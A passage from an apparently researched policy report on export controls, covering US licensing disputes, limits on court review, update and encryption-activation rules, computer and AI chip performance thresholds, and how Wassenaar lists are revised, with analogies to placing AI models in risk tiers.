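Commerce shares licence applications with Defense, Energy and State, and each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, a panel of officials from the departments. Under a 1995 executive order, a department that loses there can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. This gives the other departments a regular say in licensing, which they never had in Commerce's classification rulings.

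Even so, the procedure has had problems. Officials from the reviewing departments told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to start a formal dispute, because a dispute gave them access to information about the buyer that BIS kept in separate systems. Defense also identified seven licences from which it said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had already agreed to. BIS acknowledged doing so for five, explaining that the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or did not apply to the sale. Defense officials discovered the changes only when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new ones. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions.

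### How far courts can review these decisions

Most people who challenge a US federal agency in court rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 largely closes that route. Its clause, reproduced in Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts officials' functions under the statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review sections, with two exceptions that concern penalties. The exemption covers both classification rulings and licence decisions. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had already exempted Commerce's actions in the same way, according to a National Academies Press volume.

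A company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave the department. Those claims are harder to win than a claim that BIS misread a list entry. If a court hears a case, BIS rules let the government show the judge classified evidence without showing it to the company.

State's decisions are hard to challenge too. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing which items State's regulations designate as defence articles. State has also long treated its export rules as exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act because they concern foreign affairs. In March 2025 it issued a notice extending this argument to trade more broadly. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected judges to decide for themselves what counts as foreign affairs.

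For most exporters, then, the last word on a classification belongs to a senior official in the department that made it.

### The European Union and Wassenaar

In the European Union, an exporter unsure how to classify an item asks its national authority. Each authority interprets the common EU list for itself, so two member states can classify the same product differently. National and Commission officials discuss such differences in a coordination group, which cannot overrule a national decision. The EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of a list entry, though normally only after a national court refers a case to it.

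The Wassenaar Arrangement has no body to settle disputes between members over what an entry covers. GAO pointed out in 2007 that the international export control groups cannot enforce their rules because they are voluntary. The groups also need consensus, so a single member can block a reform. Members that agree on an entry may still disagree about the risk. In 2002 GAO reported that the United States was the only Wassenaar member concerned about China's purchases of chip-making equipment, and that the Arrangement had not affected China's ability to buy it.

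### Who places an AI model in a tier

AI developers now mostly classify their own models. A developer adds up the training compute, runs or commissions tests and decides which risk tier fits, often using information that nobody outside the company has. The 2025 US controls on model weights, which the Commerce Department soon said it would rescind, let a developer ask BIS for an official ruling that ECCN 4E091 did not cover its model. The grounds for such a ruling were that training the model had taken fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. Few other rules specify who decides when a regulator, an outside tester or a rival company thinks that a model is in the wrong tier.

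## When a software update or unlock makes a product a different item

After classifying a product, a company usually keeps changing it by sending out patches, adding features and selling keys that unlock built-in functions. Before sending a change to a customer abroad, the company has to work out whether its existing permission covers the change and whether the changed product still belongs under the same list entry. US export rules treat these as separate matters, and a change can fall outside the old permission without moving the product to a new entry.

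### Correcting errors and adding functions

A patch for controlled software is itself software, so sending one abroad is another export. The Commerce Department's regulations include a standing permission for software updates so that companies don't need a new licence for every bug fix. eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, as in force in June 2026, covers updates that "are intended for and are limited to correction of errors". These updates "may not enhance the functional capacities of the original software". The company must have exported the original lawfully, and it can send the update only to the same recipient.

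Suppose a company is licensed to sell engine design software to a foreign manufacturer, and discovers that the program rounds some temperatures wrongly. It can send a correction without asking anyone. That permission covers only corrections, so it doesn't apply if the same release also lets the customer model a new kind of turbine blade. The company could send the correction by itself and check separately whether the new feature needs a licence.

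If an update fails this test, the company loses one permission and has to classify the new version as it would any other export. Failing does not in itself make the update illegal. Many updates don't need to pass the test, because the software needs no licence for its destination.

The wording about correcting errors appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), so it is at least 25 years old. It makes no exception for small changes, so a trivial new feature fails just as a major one does. The section also does not define "functional capacities". A patch that fixes a very slow calculation may let customers solve problems that used to take too long. Whether that is a correction or an enhancement depends on what the program was supposed to do, which a software company can normally check in its own specification.

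The rule for technical documents is stricter. A company can send a revised copy of controlled technology to the same recipient only if the revisions are "solely editorial" and the documents concern the identical item. It must also have no reason to believe that the recipient has misused the technology. Fixing the spelling in a manual counts as editorial, but fixing a wrong temperature in a manufacturing recipe probably doesn't, because the recipient learns something new. A similar correction in a program, however, could count as a bug fix.

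### When a change to encryption needs a new review

The most detailed US rules on changed products concern encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Armies and every web browser use it, and governments have gradually freed most of it from licensing. Much of what remains controlled can be exported under a licence exception set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*.

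For most products under this exception, the company classifies the product itself and can export immediately. For more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, tools for breaking into networks and unusual encryption methods, the company must send BIS a classification request and, for many destinations, wait 30 days. If BIS has not objected by then, the company can export. BIS can pause the waiting period while it gathers information, and can demand more technical details even after the 30 days end.

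A company needs to make a new request if it changes the product's "cryptographic functionality", such as the algorithm. The same applies if it changes any other technical characteristic that affects eligibility for the exception, such as how much encrypted data the product can carry per second. The company doesn't need a new request for a change of name, for patches, upgrades and later releases, or for updates to the encryption software in an otherwise unchanged product.

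A gateway that connects a firm's offices over an encrypted link counts as sensitive network infrastructure if its keys are longer than 80 bits and it can carry at least 250 megabits of encrypted traffic per second. The maker can export a gateway that carries 200 megabits per second on the basis of its own classification, provided the gateway has no other sensitive feature. If new firmware raises the capacity to 300, the maker has to send BIS a classification request, wait 30 days before exporting to many destinations, and apply for a licence to sell to some foreign governments. A patch for a flaw in the gateway's encryption library triggers none of these requirements.

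However, firmware that takes the gateway from 200 to 300 megabits is also an "upgrade", and the regulation exempts upgrades without specifying which ones. The exemption presumably covers only those that leave the encryption and the product's eligibility unchanged, since otherwise a maker could avoid the duty by calling any change an upgrade. An archived answer to exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security supports this reading, because it let companies keep using old rulings as long as the item's cryptographic functionality had not changed.

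This test is narrower than the one for software updates because it covers only changes to the properties that determined the product's classification. A new billing screen is an enhancement because it adds a function to the gateway, but it needs no new encryption review. This spares companies and officials much pointless work, though it relies on everyone knowing which properties matter.

Export control also relies on companies to notice when an update changes a product's classification. Before 2010, they had to wait 30 days for a technical review, even for less sensitive encryption products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced that wait with a registration and a yearly report of the company's own classifications. BIS (2021) then dropped the yearly report for certain mass-market products. If the maker of one of these products changes its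 encryption and classifies the new version itself, BIS may never learn of the change.

If a product's encryption "can be easily changed by the user", the product belongs in the more sensitive group when the maker first exports it, even though nobody has changed anything yet. If a product has an "open cryptographic interface", which lets customers add their own encryption, the exception covers only customers based in countries on a favoured list.

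### Encryption that a key switches on

Makers often build one version of a device and disable some functions until the customer pays for them. If strong encryption is one of those functions, the device contains everything the control list describes, but the buyer cannot yet use the encryption.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in December 2010 on how to treat devices with disabled encryption, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) put the agreement into US law the following May. A device fell outside the main encryption entry, ECCN 5A002.a, if its encryption was unusable or could be made usable only through "cryptographic activation". This meant enabling the encryption through a secure mechanism that the manufacturer had put in place and tied to the particular item or customer, such as a licence key based on the device's serial number.

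The same rule added paragraphs for hardware, software and technology that raise a product's encryption to the controlled level. The maker can therefore ship the locked device under a less restrictive classification, but must classify the key that unlocks the encryption before exporting it, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms. A key for sensitive network equipment counts as sensitive network equipment too. Once the customer has used the key, the encryption controls also apply to the device. BIS described this as a clarification of existing policy, not a new control.

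The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) acknowledged that manufacturers could use the first definition to get round the controls, but did not explain how. The method can probably be inferred from the new wording, which required the maker to tie the mechanism to a single unit, or to one customer for several units of the item. BIS explained that a single key for several types of product did not qualify, and that changing or upgrading the controlled encryption in a product already exported did not qualify either. Without these limits, a maker could have shipped a whole product range as "locked" and then released one key for all of it, or passed off a major upgrade as an activation.

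Later revisions mostly moved existing wording. The Wassenaar 2016 rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls it, moved the release for locked devices from a note into the entry without changing its scope. The security requirement later moved from the definition into the entry. Since the 2021 rule, the entry has covered encryption that the user can switch on "by any means other than secure 'cryptographic activation'". BIS again called the change editorial.

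A device with a secure lock is therefore classified by what the buyer can do with it as shipped, while a device with a weak lock is classified as if it had no lock. The rules offer little help in judging whether a lock is secure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* mentions licence keys and digitally signed certificates as possible mechanisms, but doesn't specify how hard they must be to defeat. It also doesn't explain what happens if a lock is secure at export and someone publishes a way round it a year later.

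Global Affairs Canada's *Export permits for cryptographic items* states that a product with unused or dormant encryption is still an encryption item, and that exporters must check it against the list.

### Built-in limits and hidden capacity in hardware

Export controls have no general rule on locked functions outside encryption, and their treatment varies from entry to entry. For example, an exporter classifies a frequency changer under ECCN 3A225 with its software cap in place, even though different software could remove the cap.

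The rules are stricter for metal-cutting machine tools. ECCN 2B001 covers sufficiently precise tools that "can be equipped" for numerical control (control by a computer program). A tool can fall under the entry even if it leaves the factory without the control electronics, as long as the manufacturer's specifications show that a customer could add them.

Precision was harder to define because software can improve it. Until 2015 the entry used positioning accuracy, which measures how close a tool comes to its target position. Suppose a tool set to move to 100 millimetres always stops at about 100.010, give or take 0.001. Its controller can store the regular 10-micrometre error and subtract it, which engineers call compensation. The tool then misses by about 1 micrometre instead of 10, with the same mechanical parts.

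The 2015 rule mentions a compensation loophole in the old measure but doesn't explain it. A maker could probably sell a tool with poor compensation, or none, and supply better software later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the measure with "unidirectional positioning repeatability", which records how widely the stopping points scatter when the tool approaches its target from one direction. Compensation cannot reduce that scatter. BIS described the new figure as representing "the best possible accuracy" of a machine tool, so exporters now measure something close to the best the tool can do, regardless of how well it has been tuned.

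For milling and turning tools with five or more axes, the new repeatability limits ranged from 1.1 to 6 micrometres, depending on how far the axes travel. Older machines were hard to classify because their makers had often never published a repeatability figure. As a rough guide, BIS passed on an estimate that a machine's accuracy figure was one to three times its repeatability figure. A used tool with an accuracy of 6 micrometres might therefore have a repeatability anywhere from 2 to 6 micrometres, which is too wide a range to settle a close case.

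Officials have taken a similar approach to some materials. ECCN 1C008 covers certain plastics whose glass transition temperature, the point at which they begin to soften, is above 290 °C. Makers sometimes sell these plastics as a partly hardened varnish. Since 2011, exporters have had to test a properly cured sample that has reached its full capability, whatever state they ship the product in.

A limit can also help the exporter if it is part of the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) released certain sensors for faint light that were "limited by design" to low sensitivity at wavelengths beyond 760 nanometres, roughly where visible light gives way to infrared. The Bureau also added a note explaining what counts as a mechanism that limits the sensor's response.

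Sometimes the government monitors the upgrade instead of the original product. Under the 2012 rule, companies had to report exports of high-performance computers to the Computer Tier 3 group of countries. They also had to report equipment sent to enhance computers already there, if the performance exceeded 3 Weighted TeraFLOPS. The 2015 rule added detailed limits for accessories that extend the frequency range of electronic test instruments. Without these limits, a customer could buy a modest instrument and bring it up to a controlled level with a separate purchase.

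### Three changes to an AI model

AI companies could apply the fix-or-enhancement test to a model they have already placed in a risk tier. The test works well for some bug fixes. If the software that runs a model crashes or displays the wrong price, repairing it corrects an error without adding to what the model can do.

Other repairs are harder to classify. If a fault garbled the model's requests to its tools, fixing it could raise the model's test scores considerably. An ordinary program has a specification, so its maker can tell whether a patch restores an intended function or adds a new one. Nobody writes a complete specification of what a large AI model can do, so the developer has to rely on earlier tests, which show only the least that the model could do at the time. AI testers have no equivalent of the machine tool measure, which stays the same however well someone sets up the controller.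 Similarly, a developer may regard a refusal to answer a harmless chemistry question as a bug, but fixing it may also lead the model to answer some dangerous questions.

If a developer supplies a connection between a model and a new tool, that is an enhancement, because the system gains a function. But the test puts a calendar and a tool for running code in the same class, although the code tool can make a model far more capable. And if a customer connects the tool, the developer has released no update to apply the test to.

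The encryption rule is a better model here, because a company would need a new review only if the tool affected the dangerous abilities that decided the tier. But an AI developer may have to repeat much of its safety testing to learn whether a tool affects those abilities, whereas a gateway's maker can measure the gateway's speed directly.

Fine-tuning a model for a particular field, such as contract law, is also clearly an enhancement, since its purpose is to improve the model. But classifying it as an enhancement doesn't help much in judging risk. The fine-tuned model may be much better at contracts and no more dangerous than before. Yet the same training may weaken its safeguards, and a developer that checks only the functions it meant to add would miss this.

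The rules on cryptographic activation fit safeguards better, because they cover abilities that a product already has but that are locked. The developer of a hosted model could lift some safeguards for one approved customer, much as a manufacturer issues a key tied to one buyer. The comparison is imperfect, since encryption is normally either on or off, while a user may get past a model's safeguards on some questions and not on others. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards cheaply. If regulators treated those safeguards as BIS treats a weak lock on encryption, they would ignore them and set the model's tier by what it can do without safeguards.

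## Numerical thresholds and how they age

The encryption rule sets a limit of 250 megabits per second for network gateways, and that figure is the only reason a maker needs a new review when new firmware takes a gateway past it. Limits like this go out of date as technology improves, even if the product stays the same. The US limit on computer exports rose almost a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002. Officials replaced the first limit on AI chips after about a year.

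### Computer limits from 1992 to 2002

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. An Intel 386, then a common desktop processor, scored about 6. From 1992, exporting any computer above 195 MTOPS, the limit that then defined a supercomputer, required a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

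In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the speed above which a sale to these countries needed a licence. Most of the dates come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the 1999 figures from the Federal Register (1999).

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
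| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones (6,500 from early 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials set separate limits for civilian and military buyers because they judged that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones. By 2000 the parts were widely sold, and officials dropped the distinction, as the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explains.

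After the 1996 increase, exporters sent computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO (1998). Congress, worried about the spread of weapons, added requirements to the defence act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify Commerce before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within 10 days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. The report had to cover whether comparable computers were available abroad, all their potential military uses and how those uses would affect national security.

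Officials based the August 2000 increase on industry forecasts. Manufacturers expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the government set the limit at 28,000. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the President's report discussed only 22 of the 172 military uses that a government-sponsored study had found at speeds up to the new limit. The study's researchers had also asked US security agencies which countries could make good use of such computers, and received few answers.

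The forecast behind the 2002 increase in the limit was wrong. An industry group had asked for a higher limit, and the President's report predicted that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, early that year. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Few buyers in Tier 3 countries seemed to want such machines, either. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the US Defense Department's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO they had based the limit on the market and on what the government could control, not on military uses.

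The United States also raised the limit without waiting for its partners. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, which gave US exporters an advantage. The members agreed to raise theirs in December 2002, and the United States changed its control list to match a year later, according to *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

GAO also found the justification for the January 2001 increase inadequate, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached a similar conclusion about the report justifying the limit set in February 2006. These findings show that the reports to Congress were weak, not that each increase was a mistake. Defense officials doubted that anyone could list every military use of a computer. A limit below the speed of mass-market machines would also have been very hard to enforce, although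 wide availability doesn't make a computer less useful for designing weapons.

Officials sometimes forgot a number. One provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress of certain sales to countries the United States considered supporters of terrorism. After 1998 the main computer control started at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer applied to anything. It stayed in the regulations until 2006, when the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it.

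### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

A limit on each machine works only if a buyer cannot build a fast computer out of slower ones. In a cluster, many ordinary computers work on parts of the same problem and exchange results over a network. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. That was two and a half times the limit the government set the following year, but no single machine in such a cluster needed a licence.

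Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, according to a US weapons laboratory's analysis cited by GAO. Some of the software was free online, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming. One Indian computing centre advertised its own cluster design even though the United States had listed the centre as a buyer that might divert goods to weapons programmes.

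Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Adding up the MTOPS ratings of a cluster's machines overstated its power, because the total ignored the time the machines spent distributing tasks and exchanging results. Some problems cannot be divided into parts, and some battlefield calculations must be finished faster than a cluster can manage.

US officials disagreed about how much clustering mattered. The State Department told GAO in 2002 that it had made it impossible to control fast computers effectively. A Defense Department analysis had concluded the previous October that a cluster could not match a stand-alone machine. Both departments may have been partly right. A cluster gave a foreign weapons programme some of the computing power that the limit was meant to deny it, and each increase in the limit let the programme buy machines it had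 struggled to match with clusters.

GAO collected 12 ideas to repair or replace the system. The government could count processors instead of operations, but engineers did not agree on what a processor was. It could use a standard speed test, but the result depended on the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers could get round any particular test. It could also require a licence for any machine fast enough to join a published list of the world's 500 fastest, so that the limit would rise automatically. None of these three ideas dealt with clusters. Controlling the network equipment would have addressed them, but factories in many countries already made it cheaply.

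Scaffolding creates a similar problem for AI rules that assess one model at a time, because it is also software that gets more out of the parts it connects. But anyone with a scaffold can copy it for free, whereas the owner of a cluster has to buy every machine. The gains from scaffolding are also less predictable, because extra copies of a model sometimes add nothing, while more computers usually speed up a problem that divides well.

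### A better formula, which also aged

By 2006 the MTOPS rating was ranking computers badly. It counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for sound and video, so it could overstate a machine's power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which US officials considered more important for national security.

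Adjusted Peak Performance, the formula that replaced it, counts only 64-bit arithmetic and gives vector processors three times the weight of others. The new limit was 0.75 Weighted TeraFLOPS. A vector machine therefore needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9), and any other machine above 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3). The government chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters on the list of the 500 fastest computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected licence applications to fall by 90 per cent, or only six applications, over the next six months.

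The formula compared computers more fairly, but the limit still went out of date. The government raised it in 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2016, and by August 2026 it stood at 70, or 93 times the original figure. The required report to Congress could add to the delay. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Wassenaar members agreed on the first increase in December 2009, but the President's report did not go to Congress until February 2011. Later increases could be faster. BIS put the one agreed in December 2011 into force about seven months later, and the one agreed in December 2015 took nine months, as the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) shows.

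### AI chips designed to fit under the limit

The first US limit on AI chips, in October 2022, was ECCN 3A090. It covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The rule included connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

A manufacturer could avoid the control by reducing either figure. Nvidia's A100 had a score of 4,992 and a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. For Chinese customers, Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same score but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It also made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with a slower connection. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connection did not prevent large-scale training.

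The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these tests that October. One commenter had complained that only a few specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but said it was simplifying the calculations. The new entry dropped connection speed and used two other measures.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is based on a chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total:

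TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bits per number)

Manufacturers normally count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can multiply the advertised rate by the number of bits. The exporter must use the rate for "dense" calculations, which do not skip zeros. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the area made with advanced transistors. Without this measure, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each under the TPP limit, and the customer could connect them.

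Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers two groups of less powerful chips. Chips in the first have a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. Chips in the second have a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
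| Dense 8-bit operations per second | 624 trillion | 624 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 4,992 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Chip area | 826 mm² | 826 mm² | about 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04 | 6.04 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91 |
| Connection to other chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Covered by the 2022 limits? | Yes | No | No |
| Covered by the 2023 limits? | Yes, 3A090.a | Yes, 3A090.a | No |

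The A800 came under control because its slower connection no longer exempted it. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H20, which falls just outside 3A090.b. At the H20's performance density of 2.91, the control applies from a TPP of 2,400, and the chip's TPP is 1.3 per cent below that.

The H20 is much slower than the A100 at arithmetic, with less than half the TPP, but it can read data from its memory at 4 terabytes per second, about twice as fast as the best A100. When a large model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. The H20 could therefore be the better chip for running some models, but neither TPP nor performance density measures memory speed. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, despite the chip's low TPP.

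### The chip limits up to November 2026

Regulators have since paid more attention to memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes a December 2024 rule that added high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind used in AI chips, to the control list as 3A090.c. That paragraph applies to memory sold separately, so it did not cover the H20.

In January 2026, memory bandwidth also became a test for licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China and Macau only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800, though its TPP is more than three times the limit in 3A090.a.

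The rule of 19 November 2026 mainly concerns who uses the chips and where. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives no new performance figures for 3A090. The rule does set a threshold for remote access, which is controlled when a data centre provides certain foreign companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equal to about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, operators have to add together the TPP of linked data centres that work as a single unit, so they cannot stay under the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings.

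The November rule also addresses doubts about a chip's true performance. Chip factories and packaging companies already had to presume that certain advanced chips fell under 3A090.a unless they could show otherwise. They now have fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent company is based in certain countries.

### Why governments keep using numbers

Numerical thresholds let companies plan ahead. They are also easy to check and leave much less to dispute than a test such as "specially designed". An exporter can calculate the A100's TPP from the manufacturer's published figures with one multiplication, and an official can repeat this in a minute.

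According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, supporters of the MTOPS limit made a similar case, saying that it provided a common scale and some continuity, and that an imperfect measure was better than none. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in 2001 that no single measure could capture a computer system's performance, and wanted to end the controls on fast computers.

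Predictable limits help honest exporters plan, but they also let Nvidia design chips that fell just under them. Regulators can add a second measure, as they did in 2023, but that makes the rule more complicated and may still leave a gap. They can also restrict a particular chip by letter, but then companies can no longer rely on the published numbers.

Ordinary products that come to exceed a limit are easier to deal with, because officials can see the trend and schedule regular reviews. In 1997, experts convened by the Defense Department recommended reassessing any measure of computer performance every two years. Combinations of products are the hardest to control with a number, since even a limit on total computing power works only if someone tracks what customers connect after the sale.

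Rules that sort AI models into tiers by training compute have many of the same strengths and weaknesses. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but they can also stop just below the threshold. Better training methods can make the threshold too lenient, while cheaper computing can make it too strict by bringing ordinary models above it. Like the limit on single computers, the threshold doesn't count what users gain by combining parts.

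## How control lists are revised, and how items come off them

An outdated entry stays in force until a government rewrites it. For most dual-use items, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement first agree on the change, and each then writes it into its own law. A new entry usually takes most of a year to reach national law, and some have taken much longer. Removing an item can be even harder, and for commercial satellites it required an act of Congress.

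### The yearly Wassenaar cycle

A change to the list begins as a proposal from a member government. Technical officials from the member states negotiate the wording and numbers of the year's proposals in the Experts Group. The text they agree on goes to the plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, usually held in Vienna in December. If a proposal fails, its sponsor can bring it back the next year. The discussions are confidential, so exporters normally see only the result.

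The members are supposed to put the changes into national law as soon as possible. The table shows how long the United States took. Most of the dates come from four Bureau of Industry and Security rules: *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018), *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation* (2020), *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) and *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The members held no plenary in 2020 because of the pandemic.

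| Members agreed | US rule published | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | October 2018 | 10 months |
| December 2018 | September 2020 | 21 months |
| December 2019 | October 2020 (emerging technologies) | 10 months |
| | March 2021 (everything else) | 15 months |
| December 2021 | August 2022 (four technologies) | 8 months |
| | February 2023 (everything else) | 14 months |
| December 2022 | October 2023 | 10 months |

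BIS twice split a year's decisions and dealt with the most urgent ones first. It issued the first rule on the 2019 decisions on 5 October 2020, according to Inside Defense. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes* lists the four technologies from the 2021 decisions that BIS acted on early: two new semiconductor materials, design software for an advanced type of transistor, and a combustion method for gas turbines.

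Some of the changes left until later made the rules less strict. In 2019 the members agreed to narrow an entry on heat-resistant ceramic fibres. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the old entry covered many fibres unsuitable for the demanding structural uses it was meant for. The old entry stayed in US law for another 15 months.

The European Union has updated its list more regularly. The European Commission adopted a new list every September from 2023 to 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). After each adoption, the European Parliament and the member governments have two months to object. The list that reflected the 2024 decisions took effect on 15 November 2025. The next one took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). Each took effect about 11 months after the relevant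 plenary.

### What one member can block

If one member uses the consensus rule to block an addition, the others can still control the item under their own laws. A blocked removal is harder to work around, because members have promised to control everything on the list. They can reduce the effect of an unwanted entry by granting licences freely, but the item stays on the list and exporters still have to do the paperwork.

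Russia has been a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement from the start. The Arrangement grew out of talks in the early 1990s, when Western governments wanted to open the high-technology market to Russia, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many members have been trying to keep advanced technology away from Russia, which has a veto over the list.

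SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of events in 2025 by a Swedish peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list while smaller updates continued. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* is less specific, describing Russia as blocking updates to the list since 2022. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) supports SIPRI's version. In December 2025 the members revised entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged no longer had any military significance.

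A US Commerce Department official suggested that the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for removing a member such as Russia, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering 'what comes next' for multilateral export control regimes*. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed either excluding Russia or carrying on without it, WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reported. Russia was still a member at the end of 2025, but by then governments had found ways to act without its consent.

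### Adding controls without consensus

France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden began with national lists of controlled emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells points out that these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so a company with factories in two of these countries might need a licence to export from one but not the other.

In September 2024 the United States imposed worldwide licence requirements on certain quantum computing, chip-making and 3D-printing items. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* describes an exception for countries that have adopted comparable controls. The exception gives other governments a reason to copy the American entries, because their companies can then buy the items without waiting for a licence. The US government decides which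 foreign controls are comparable.

The EU could not simply add the blocked items, because its regulation tied the common list to international commitments. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission treated these commitments as a basis for adding the items to the EU list, even though the items were not on the Wassenaar list. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) calls the result "Wassenaar minus one".

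The 2025 update covered quantum computers and their cooling systems, several kinds of chip-making equipment, machines for making peptides, and other items, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) that the Commission used the same approach in September 2026 to add more chip-making equipment and advanced computing chips. Britain planned similar additions for early December 2026, which the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) presents as part of the country's wider international commitments.

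These arrangements let willing governments act together without Russia's agreement. They also mean that exporters can no longer find what most advanced economies control in one international list. Members outside the coalition may keep selling the items, and the coalition has no common procedure for removing an item that its members each added to their own lists.

### Intrusion software

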